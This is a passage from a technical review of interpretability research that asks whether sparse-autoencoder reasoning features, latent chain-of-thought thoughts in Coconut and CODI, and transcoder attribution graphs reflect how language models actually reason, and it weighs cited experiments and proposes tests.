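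The measurements also depend on wording. Cheng and colleagues measure "metacognition" by counting occurrences of 16 phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me". Suppressing feature 28634 raised the count by 34 per 1,000 tokens, while suppressing 4416 lowered it by 19. The features therefore affect how often the model writes such phrases, but the counts don't show whether they affect how much it monitors its own reasoning.

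### Why sparsity could favour cue words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed sceptical case in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, another ICML paper. They accept that some features reliably separate reasoning text from other text, but argue that SAEs inherently tend to pick up the words that accompany reasoning.

Their theorem uses a simplified activation with two parts:

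h = a v₁ + b g

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction v₁. The second is a random vector *g* that represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread evenly over *m* other dimensions, with an average squared length of 1. Ma and colleagues assume that the SAE already has a perfect set of directions, all at right angles, so anything it loses is due to the sparsity penalty λ.

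With directions at right angles, the SAE can choose each strength *z* separately. If the true amount along a direction is *x*, it minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive *x*, setting the slope to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If *x* is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. Negative amounts shrink towards zero in the same way. So the penalty shrinks the amount of each direction by λ/2, and amounts smaller than that become zero.

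Suppose λ is 0.5, so the penalty subtracts 0.25, and let *a* and *b* both be 1. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared size. The varied part is spread across m dimensions, with a typical size of 1/√m in each. That size is 0.25 with 16 dimensions, right at the cutoff, but only 0.083 with 144, so the penalty removes almost all of the varied part.

The theorem puts an upper limit on the average squared size of what survives from the varied part:

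b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

The limit is about 0.48 for 16 dimensions, where *u* is 1, and about 0.003 for 144 dimensions, where *u* is 3. The actual losses are even larger, since the exact expression in the proof gives about 0.15 and 0.0004.

How far this applies to real SAEs depends on the penalty and on how models represent reasoning. With a penalty of 0.1, the exact expression keeps about 35% of the varied part even at 144 dimensions. More importantly, a random vector spread evenly over many dimensions is about the worst case for a sparse method. If reasoning partly consists of recurring operations, such as subtracting or checking a unit, an SAE could learn a direction for each one. That direction would be strong whenever the operation occurred, and the penalty would not remove it.

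Ma and colleagues also prove a version for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, *K*. The share of the varied part that survives is at most

(K / m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2)

At 144 dimensions, this bound is 9% for one feature, but it exceeds 100% for eleven features and so no longer rules anything out. They describe the theory as motivation for their experiments, and it should be given little weight without those experiments.

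### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a "genuine reasoning feature":

1. It is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 passages of written reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long. They took the 100 features that differed most between the two sets, measured by Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by their typical spread). They repeated this for several models and layers and for two reasoning datasets, s1K and General Inquiry. For the DeepSeek model they used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but they chose features by this comparison and didn't specifically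 test the 46 features described above.

They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text, usually three in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them and counted only the largest effect. The table gives the share of candidates by effect size, with s1K as the source of reasoning text. Large means a *d* of at least 0.8, medium at least 0.5 and small at least 0.2.

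| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

Inserting a few tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations, and 43% to 96% when the appendices are included. The headline result gives the narrower range for all 22 configurations. Both ranges include small effects. The share of candidates with a large effect was 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 8% or less in the two Gemma 2 models, so the result is strong for some models and fairly weak for others.

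For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, Ma and colleagues also compared how strong the features were on each kind of text. The average strength was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on real reasoning, so the inserted words closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertions closed only 36% of the gap. A few very strong features dominate the averages, and for a typical candidate feature, real reasoning increases the strength much more than inserting three words does.

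The top features also depended on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for s1K and General Inquiry. This weakens the claim that these features are a model's general mechanism for reasoning.

### Counterexamples from a language model

For features that survived the insertion test, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects and to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the feature above half its maximum strength on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of reasoning that kept the feature below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early after finding three of each. None of the 248 features examined this way in the main experiments qualified as genuine reasoning features, and neither did any of the 117 others from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

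One Gemma-3-4B feature, number 13118, was active on reasoning that splits a task into parts, such as multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100 to get 63 times 400. It was also active on Gemini's instructions for packing china: "I need to wrap the plates separately. First, I'll cushion the cups individually". It was barely active on a paraphrase about working out the time from ten-thirty to noon by "counting the minutes up to eleven plus the full hour that follows".

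The paraphrase is good evidence against the label, because it still splits the calculation into two parts. The china example is less convincing, because packing plates and cups separately also splits a task into parts, so a feature for that idea should respond. Another feature, 163, was active on directions to a ruined temple that say what tourists "first need" to do and what comes "then". These directions are a plan, though they may not be reasoning in the sense of deduction.

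Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem and lose the reasoning. In one original passage, the writer decides how to answer: "I first needed to consider the current state of AI research". The paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing quickly. It keeps the conclusion but drops the deciding, so a feature for planning an answer should stop activating. Running the whole procedure on features with well-supported labels would be a useful check. If a language model searching for counterexamples also finds them for those features, the score of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence about reasoning.

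### Strict criteria and mixed features

Ma and colleagues call their definition "intentionally strict" and limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning behind it, or reasoning spread over many features. Both seem likely. If models usually write "wait" when they change course, a network could naturally learn one feature that combines the word with the change of course. That feature would fail the second criterion even if the model used it to change course. And if several features jointly carry a step, each might fail on its own even though the group would pass.

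Steering experiments only partly support the sceptics. When Ma and colleagues strengthened three features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another, although they summarise the effect on benchmarks as "minimal changes". These features clearly influence the model, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they represent reasoning. Galichin and colleagues found improvements at the same nominal strength, but in a different model and after screening 46 features for the most helpful ones.

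A better reply is to build features that pass the tests. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each of five relations, including planning and backtracking, they selected one feature and fixed its threshold before testing it on new text. When they removed cue words, the passage-level feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the examples, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. They also report that the passage-level features mostly did not activate on passages that kept the cues but not the reasoning.

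This is the best evidence that the failure comes partly from how researchers train and choose features, rather than from there being nothing to find. A random feature was also about twice as likely to represent a high-level idea in the passage-level SAE (34.8% compared with 17.2%). But the reasoning tests only measure detection in text the model reads. They don't show whether the model uses the backtracking feature when it abandons one of its own approaches.

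### Stability across training runs

If a feature is part of how a model reasons, it should not depend on the random seed used to initialize the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAE features often do. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, runs that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features. They recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

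Larger dictionaries appear to be less stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that in an SAE with 512 features, 91.8% of them had a match in another run, compared with 87.0% for 4,096 features and 54.5% for 32,768. However, the largest SAE also allowed more features to be active at once. The SAEs in the reasoning studies have between 2,048 and 65,536 features, so some of those features may well disappear with a different seed.

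Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in almost all of them or in almost none.

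The unstable features tended to track surface wording. Automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Checking that features are stable across seeds would therefore remove some of the weakest candidates, but it wouldn't settle the dispute, because detectors for single words can also be stable.

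The unstable features also shared a region of the activation space that was roughly the same across training runs, though each run divided it into different directions. A chain through one of these features could therefore have a real basis in the model even though the exact feature varies between runs. The whole region is then a better candidate for a step in the chain than any one feature in it.

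### Random baselines

A feature dictionary should also beat one with random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers set either the part of the SAE that detects features or the part that rebuilds activations to random values, froze it, and trained the rest. Substituting the rebuilt activations into the model harmed its predictions only modestly more than substituting those from a fully trained SAE. When they let the random directions shift slightly during training, the result closely matched an ordinary SAE and sometimes did better. The frozen versions trailed ordinary SAEs by only 3% to 8% at identifying a property of the text from the five most informative features.

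These results show that common measures of quality can't establish that learned features are meaningful, though they don't show that the features are meaningless. An SAE may reconstruct activations accurately, and its features may predict whether a passage contains reasoning, even if none of its directions match one that the model uses. Galichin and colleagues report that their SAE explains 84.2% of the variance in the activations, but this is weak evidence that the 46 features are the right ones.

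### What would show that a feature stands for a step

Backtracking is a good test case because a reader can tell whether a model has abandoned an approach without looking for any particular word. Wang and colleagues compare "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without the usual cue "wait", with "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the cue but doesn't describe backtracking. A backtracking feature should be active on the first sentence but not the second, and SAEs trained from other seeds should contain a close match.

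Separating the feature's effect from the effect of the words is harder. A researcher could strengthen the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait", "alternatively" and similar cues. If the model still switches methods more often, the feature isn't working only by producing those words. The reverse experiment is to insert "Wait" into the model's reasoning after a mistake while removing the feature. If the model then continues with the failed method, but an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have this effect, the feature contributes more than the word alone.

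To place the feature in a chain, the researcher also has to find what activates it. Features that represent a contradiction in the work so far should activate the backtracking feature, and blocking that link should make the model less likely to backtrack. The researcher can run the same experiments on a group of features, as long as its members are chosen beforehand. If the group passes but none of its members do individually, the model has an internal step for backtracking, but a chain built from single features would not include it.

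## Can latent thoughts be read, and does the model use them?

Studies disagree about whether models use the reasoning steps that can be read from their latent thoughts to reach their answers. Researchers have mostly tested this on Coconut, which is trained by replacing written reasoning steps with latent thoughts in stages, and CODI, which is trained to make its activations after latent thoughts match those after written reasoning. The developers of both models decoded what looked like reasoning from the latent thoughts, and later studies could usually do so too.

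### Coconut as a search

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they created. Each puzzle lists rules such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to work out which category a character belongs to. The rules form a graph, so the model has to find a path from the character to the right category.

To find out what a latent thought contained, Hao and colleagues stopped Coconut's latent reasoning early, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each concept that could come next. In one puzzle, four concepts were one step away. After one latent thought, the most probable was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, the most probable concept was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from "grimpus", another of the four, and not from "lempus".

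Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, which explores every option at one depth before going deeper. In their view, the model keeps several paths open in the first thought and eliminates the bad ones in later thoughts. Across the test set, Coconut also spread its probability over more candidates after the first thought than after the second.

Coconut's control experiments give some reason to doubt that the model uses its latent thoughts. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0%. A version trained on the same schedule, but with a learned "pause" token in place of each thought, scored 96.6%, and one with no thoughts at all scored 95.5%. A model trained only on questions and answers scored 76.7%, so nearly all of Coconut's gain over it came from the training schedule. The thoughts made more difference on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 34.1%, the pause version 24.1% and the version without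 thoughts 21.6%.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, offer a simpler explanation for the search pattern. The rising probability may reflect growing confidence in an answer the model has already reached, since they found that the top candidate after a latent thought is the model's final answer. They also cite concurrent work in which models trained from scratch searched breadth-first on ProsQA, but models fine-tuned from an existing language model, as Coconut was, did not.

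### CODI as a scratchpad

Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's thoughts with vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. They treated each thought vector as if the model were about to produce a word from it, compared it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and listed the five best matches. They also listed the ten tokens that each thought attended to most, which often included the numbers used in the calculation.

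In one problem, the model's latent thoughts decoded to 20, 7 and 27, with apparently meaningless vectors in between, before it answered 9. Shen and colleagues found that, among problems CODI answered correctly, the decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time for one-step problems, 83.9% for two-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems. The model seems to store results in its latent thoughts and use them later, like a scratchpad.

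In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that in three-step problems, the third of six latent thoughts regularly held one intermediate value and the fifth held the other. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the team also used activation patching to confirm that the model needed these values.

The pattern is weaker on longer chains. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that on long sequential tasks, usually only the last intermediate value, and occasionally the last two, can be decoded from CODI's final thoughts. The thoughts probably contain more than the decoded numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results, it scored 34.0% on GSM8K, compared with 43.7% for CODI.

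### The same patterns in matched controls

If feeding vectors back into the model produces the search or the scratchpad, models without this loop shouldn't show the same pattern. Aswal and colleagues tested this with several controls, all based on GPT-2 small:

- Pause-as-thought has Coconut's training schedule but uses learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors.
- Mixed-stage Coconut keeps the loop but disturbs the schedule, by drawing training examples from other stages with a probability of 0.3.
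- Ordinary GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning have no latent training, so the researchers inserted thought positions just for decoding.

On ProsQA, pause-as-thought reproduced Coconut's search pattern without a loop. Mixed-stage Coconut reversed the pattern, with probabilities that started high near the beginning of the graph and fell with depth. The pattern therefore depends more on the training schedule than on the loop. Aswal and colleagues also note that a search needs to keep considering wrong candidates alongside the right one, but most of the probability was on concepts that led to the correct answer.

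On arithmetic, pause-as-thought contained the correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI. Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and the model trained on written reasoning all alternated between results and meaningless vectors, though less strictly than CODI. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps. When the team repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B, CODI's strict alternation disappeared.

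These controls are strong evidence against attributing the patterns to the loop. The model may still use the decoded numbers, because a transformer can also compute and store intermediate results at the position of a pause token. Researchers have to intervene on the numbers to find out whether the model uses them.

### Removing the thoughts

The simplest intervention is to skip the latent thoughts and have the model answer directly. The table shows the accuracy Aswal and colleagues measured with and without the thoughts.

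| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |

Coconut doesn't need its latent thoughts to solve ProsQA, although its developers thought it was searching on that task. It does badly on arithmetic without them. With Llama, removing the latent thoughts didn't lower any of the four models' accuracy on ProsQA.

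Mixed-stage Coconut scored higher on arithmetic when its latent thoughts were removed. This may be because its training included examples with full written reasoning throughout, so it may write out the steps when it has no latent thoughts. Its 39.1% without them is close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 scored after training on written reasoning. If the model is writing out the steps, this result is weak evidence of how well it can answer without any reasoning.

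Even the large drops are hard to interpret, because removing a thought removes its content and also changes the input format the model was trained on. *CALR* (2026) separates these effects in a different kind of latent reasoning model, which compresses images of written reasoning. Swapping in latent vectors from another problem changes only the content, while deleting them or replacing them with random vectors of equal length disrupts the format. The continuous version of the model needed vectors of the right kind, but it hardly mattered which problem they came from. Coconut's fall from 35.7% to 7.7% could also be partly due to the disrupted format. LSTR's ablations don't rule this out either, since they removed features without substituting features from another problem.

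A drop in accuracy also doesn't mean that the task requires latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer directly, with written reasoning or with latent thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training data. On GSM8K, GPT-2 with Coconut scored 0.3 points higher when answering directly than with latent thoughts. With CODI, latent thoughts raised accuracy over direct answering by 5.9 points for GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 points for Llama. Cywinski and colleagues found a 4.9-point gain for the same Llama setup. Both Llama results are far below the 24.7-point gain that Shen and colleagues reported when they compared separately trained models.

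### How much influence, and in which directions

A model that does equally well without its thoughts might still use them when it has them. To check, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They inserted activations from one question into a run on another question with a different answer, and measured how much this restored the first question's output.

On ProsQA, patching the question restored the output well, but patching the thoughts did not restore it at all. On arithmetic with GPT-2, patching individual thoughts had small effects, but patching all of them together restored the output better than patching any other position for Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and CODI. The thoughts could override a question that pointed to a different answer. This is better evidence that the models use their thoughts than removing the thoughts would provide, because the models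 still received thoughts of the usual kind and only the content changed.

With Llama, patching all the thoughts still worked for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut, even though removing them cut Coconut's accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Coconut apparently depends on having thoughts here, but their content has little influence on its answer. This fits the distinction between format and content in *CALR*.

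Aswal and colleagues then looked for the parts of a thought that matter. For each question, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which gives the direction in which a small change would increase the loss fastest. They collected these gradients over many questions and kept the few directions, *B*, that accounted for 95% of their total squared size. The intervention rescales the part of the thought *h* that lies along those directions:

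h′ = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

Setting α to 0 removes that part, setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *B* is the first axis, the result is (0, 4) when α is 0 and (30, 4) when α is 10. For comparison, the researchers did the same with an equal number of random directions.

On arithmetic, removing the gradient directions reduced every model's accuracy, while removing random directions did not. The influence therefore lies in a small part of the vector. On ProsQA, removing the gradient directions had no effect on accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed answers in Coconut and pause-as-thought significantly more often than amplifying random directions.

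Aswal and colleagues conclude from this that influence is a matter of degree, and that "used or bypassed" is the wrong question. The arithmetic results support this conclusion well. The ProsQA evidence is weaker, because they amplified the directions to as much as 100 times their natural strength.

They also tested whether the thoughts change from one to the next. On ProsQA, the best prediction of a thought in Coconut, CODI or pause-as-thought was a copy of the previous one, so there was little sign of a chain with distinct steps. On arithmetic, the thoughts changed much more in Coconut and CODI. This difference between the tasks was less clear with Llama, where Coconut's arithmetic thoughts were also almost static.

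### Recovering whole reasoning traces

Dilgren and Wiegreffe are more optimistic about reading latent thoughts. They stopped the latent reasoning early and found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any of it on ProsQA or PrOntoQA, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of theirs. They therefore looked for reasoning traces only on GSM8K, where the models needed some of their latent thoughts.

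In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search method takes the ten most likely tokens at each latent position and works backwards from 70, looking for 30 and 40 at earlier positions and then for the numbers that produce them. In Coconut's thoughts, 30, 40 and 70 appear as the top tokens in that order.

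For GPT-2 with Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the reference trace in 54% of correctly answered problems. Counting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search method take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% when the method could use numbers from the question, but 8% to 17% when it couldn't. Their latent thoughts mostly contain the results of calculations, and the search method supplies the rest of each equation.

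The traces are unlikely to be coincidences. When the researchers searched for five traces from other problems with the same number of steps, they found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. They found a correct trace in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered problems, so a readable trace is also a sign that the answer is right. However, the random traces only test whether the search is too loose. The researchers did not search pause-as-thought, the control that did well in Aswal and colleagues' decoding.

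The other method doesn't require the solution. It takes the top number at each latent position, proposes a calculation that could have produced it, and tests that calculation by changing a number in the question. For example, if the question is changed so that Carmen solved 5 crosswords, the thought that decoded to 30 should now decode to 50. With GPT-2 and Coconut, this method recovered a full trace in 93% of correctly answered problems when one of three checks had to succeed for each step, and in 67% when all three had to succeed. With Llama and Coconut, the rates were up to 49 percentage points lower.

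These checks are good evidence that the thoughts track the calculation, but they don't test whether the answer depends on the thoughts. The model could compute 30 at a latent position and then work out the answer from the question without using that 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this, and describe a recovered trace as a plausible hypothesis about how the model got its answer.

### Translating thoughts into written steps

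In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (June 2026), Chang, Bai and colleagues made the stronger claim that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. They used larger models than most other studies did, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each written step, they took the model's final-layer activation at the end of the step and averaged the latent thoughts that roughly corresponded to that step. They trained a linear map to predict the activation from this average.

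The map raised the cosine similarity between the latent thoughts and the written steps by 0.61 compared with using the thoughts unchanged. The two kinds of vector therefore share information, but that information could come from the question, which both depend on. A better baseline would be a map trained on the question's activations. If it predicted the written steps equally well, the latent thoughts would have added nothing to the prediction.

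Their interventions are more informative:

- Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%.
- Editing an early thought towards the right answer changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the method.
- Replacing all the thoughts with those from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95.0%.

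The edits show that the answer is sensitive to the thoughts. Chang and colleagues also take the edits as proof that the thoughts guide the reasoning, but a vector chosen to make a particular answer more likely could change the answer even if the model normally ignores that direction. The table of results includes no random edits of equal size for comparison.

The last result, by contrast, looks more like evidence that the content of the thoughts matters little in these models. If the model followed a plan in its thoughts, replacing it with a plan from another problem should usually change the answer. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the output towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But if the 48.3% includes any movement, however small, it is about what chance would produce.

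### Influence between thoughts

To form a chain, the thoughts also have to affect one another. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this using Coconut and CODI with GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B. They set one latent thought to zero and recomputed everything after it. On GSM8K, this changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models, often with the largest effect in the middle of the sequence. On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Larger models were less sensitive to the intervention.

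They then measured how far the effect of a change had spread by each later step. The influence of thought *t* on thought *s* is

W(t→s) = average of KL(p(s) ‖ p′(s))

where p(s) is the model's prediction for the correct answer's tokens when it has to answer after thought *s*, p′(s) is the same prediction after setting thought *t* to zero, and KL measures how different the two are.

For written reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. An even spread would give 33%, because only five of the 15 possible links among six steps connect neighbours. For latent thoughts, the share between neighbouring thoughts was much smaller, and in Coconut the strongest link from an early thought often went straight to the last one. Li and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning often skips intermediate steps.

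Their measurements don't fully support this conclusion, because W(t→s) includes influence that passes through the thoughts in between. Suppose the first thought affects only the second, and the second affects only the third. Setting the first to zero would still change the prediction at the third. If that change were larger than the one at the second, the graph would show a direct link from the first to the third that doesn't exist. To rule this out, the researchers would have to hold the intermediate thoughts fixed, much as Hanna and Ameisen held other features fixed in their planning experiments. The contrast with written reasoning is suggestive, but Li and colleagues represent each written step by only the last of its many tokens.

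In the same study, some yes-or-no questions got both answers across repeated runs. On these questions, the model's own predictions favoured one answer from early on, but a separate readout of the latent thoughts showed support for both until the last step. Whether a model seems to have settled on one answer therefore depends partly on the decoding method.

### Where the results conflict

Many of these findings are compatible because they measure different things. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show that correct traces can be read from latent thoughts in arithmetic, and Aswal and colleagues show that reading a trace doesn't establish where it comes from or what it does. Both studies find that latent thoughts are unnecessary on ProsQA, so the claim that Coconut solves these puzzles by searching in its latent thoughts now looks wrong for the fine-tuned models.

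The results on arithmetic conflict. Removing the thoughts lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 with Coconut by 28 points, so it must have changed at least 28% of the answers, while Chang and colleagues found changes in only 10.7%. Model size could explain the gap, since a larger model can solve more grade-school problems directly, and Li and colleagues also found less sensitivity in larger models. The patching results conflict more sharply. Thoughts from another question had a strong influence in GPT-2 and in both versions of CODI, but almost none in Llama with Coconut or in Chang and colleagues' transplants. So far, there seems to be no general answer to whether latent reasoning models use their thoughts, only answers for particular combinations of model, training method and task.

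All of these models are small, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and they typically use six latent thoughts. They also learned from written solutions, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest may be why their thoughts are readable at all. Models that learned latent reasoning during their original training might be much harder to decode, and so might recurrent-depth models, the design that OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study of one recurrent-depth model in which vocabulary projection became less meaningful as depth increased. *SCIT* (2026), which covers small models on synthetic arithmetic, cautions that causal results from such settings don't guarantee faithful reasoning in deployed models.

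### An experiment that could decide the matter

The most direct test is to change a thought's content and see whether the answer changes to match. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) comes close with a "twin test". The test changes one number in a question to create a twin with a different answer, inserts the model's thought for the twin into the original question, and counts how often the model then gives the twin's answer. The paper also cites earlier work in which swapping thoughts between questions changed Coconut's accuracy little, so their content probably had little influence on its answers in those tests.

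A fuller version would test single steps. In Carmen's problem, changing 3 crosswords to 5 changes the intermediate result from 30 to 50 and the answer from 70 to 90. In the original run, the researcher would replace only the thought that encodes 30 with the one that encodes 50, then recompute everything after it. The model should answer 90 if it uses that thought, and still answer 70 if it works from the question.

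Several controls would make the result convincing. The inserted thought might already contain the final answer, so the researcher should also change only the directions that encode the intermediate number. A thought that encodes 30 but comes from an unrelated problem should leave the answer at 70, and so should a random change of equal size. Running the same test on pause-as-thought would show whether the loop matters. The test should also use problems that the model can't solve when trained to answer directly.

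Testing the order of the steps requires one more intervention. After the researcher inserts 50, a later thought should decode to 90 before the model answers. If the researcher then restores that later thought to its original value but leaves 50 in place, the answer should return to 70. If the answer stays at 90, the earlier thought affected it by another route.

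## Do interventions confirm the paths that feature graphs show?

As with latent thoughts, the chain that researchers read in an attribution graph may not be the one the model uses. Graphs add another reason for doubt, because researchers calculate them from a replacement model. They describe the original model only if the two work in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers call a transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original's, which is a test of behaviour that can't distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike.

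### Why matching outputs is not enough

Two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, makes this comparison and builds a small case where a transcoder learns the wrong steps. The function it has to imitate takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. At 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises *p* and writes out the answer, adding this to the output:

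p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Unlike the original function, the transcoder treats *p* as a special case, because the sparsity penalty favours the memorised answer, which needs only one active feature for this input, over the true mechanism, which needs three.

Suppose λ is 1, *b* is 2 and no other feature is active. For *p*, the dot product is 3, so the feature has strength 1 and writes 1 in the first three places. If the second input drops to 0.5, the correct answer is (1, 0.5, 1), but the feature now has strength 0.5 and writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The transcoder's output for *p* is correct, but changing the second input changes all three outputs when it should change only the second.

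Olah calls the note very preliminary and points out that a transcoder has to match the real model at every layer, which limits how far the two can diverge. One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output changes after a small change in input. This largely removed the memorised feature in the toy case.

Trained models provide similar evidence. In the small language model from *Sparse Transformer*, whose true directions were known, a transcoder reproduced a layer's output with an error of only 1% even though its directions only partly matched the true ones. In a joint review of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, the share of influence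 on the output that a graph can trace back to the prompt through features alone, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

For chains, the most worrying error is a missing middle step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that the transcoder behind Anthropic's graphs is prone to exactly this. The LessWrong write-up of the work describes a hand-built network that computes

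(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which together detect whether each pair differs. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If both pairs differ, it outputs 2 − 1 = 1. If only one does, it outputs 0.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers of the network perfectly without activating any features in the second. Its eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs and produced the second layer's output directly. The real network can't do this, because its second layer needs the first layer's results. An ordinary transcoder also reproduced the network perfectly, and its second-layer features used the first layer's results.

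The penalty in the training loss encourages such skipping. It joins everything a feature writes into one long vector and depends on that vector's length. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one of these directions have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the later layers' outputs than when new features activate there. The write-up suggests measuring the length for each layer separately and adding the results. A commenter who tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

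Larger models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two tools can also give different explanations of the same answer. Gemma completes a line of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". With ordinary transcoders, the graph contains late-layer features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features for words about selling. Weakening the verb features changed the answer to "selling", and this also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph has no such features and suggests pure memorisation. The steering results favour the ordinary transcoders'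 explanation, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct.

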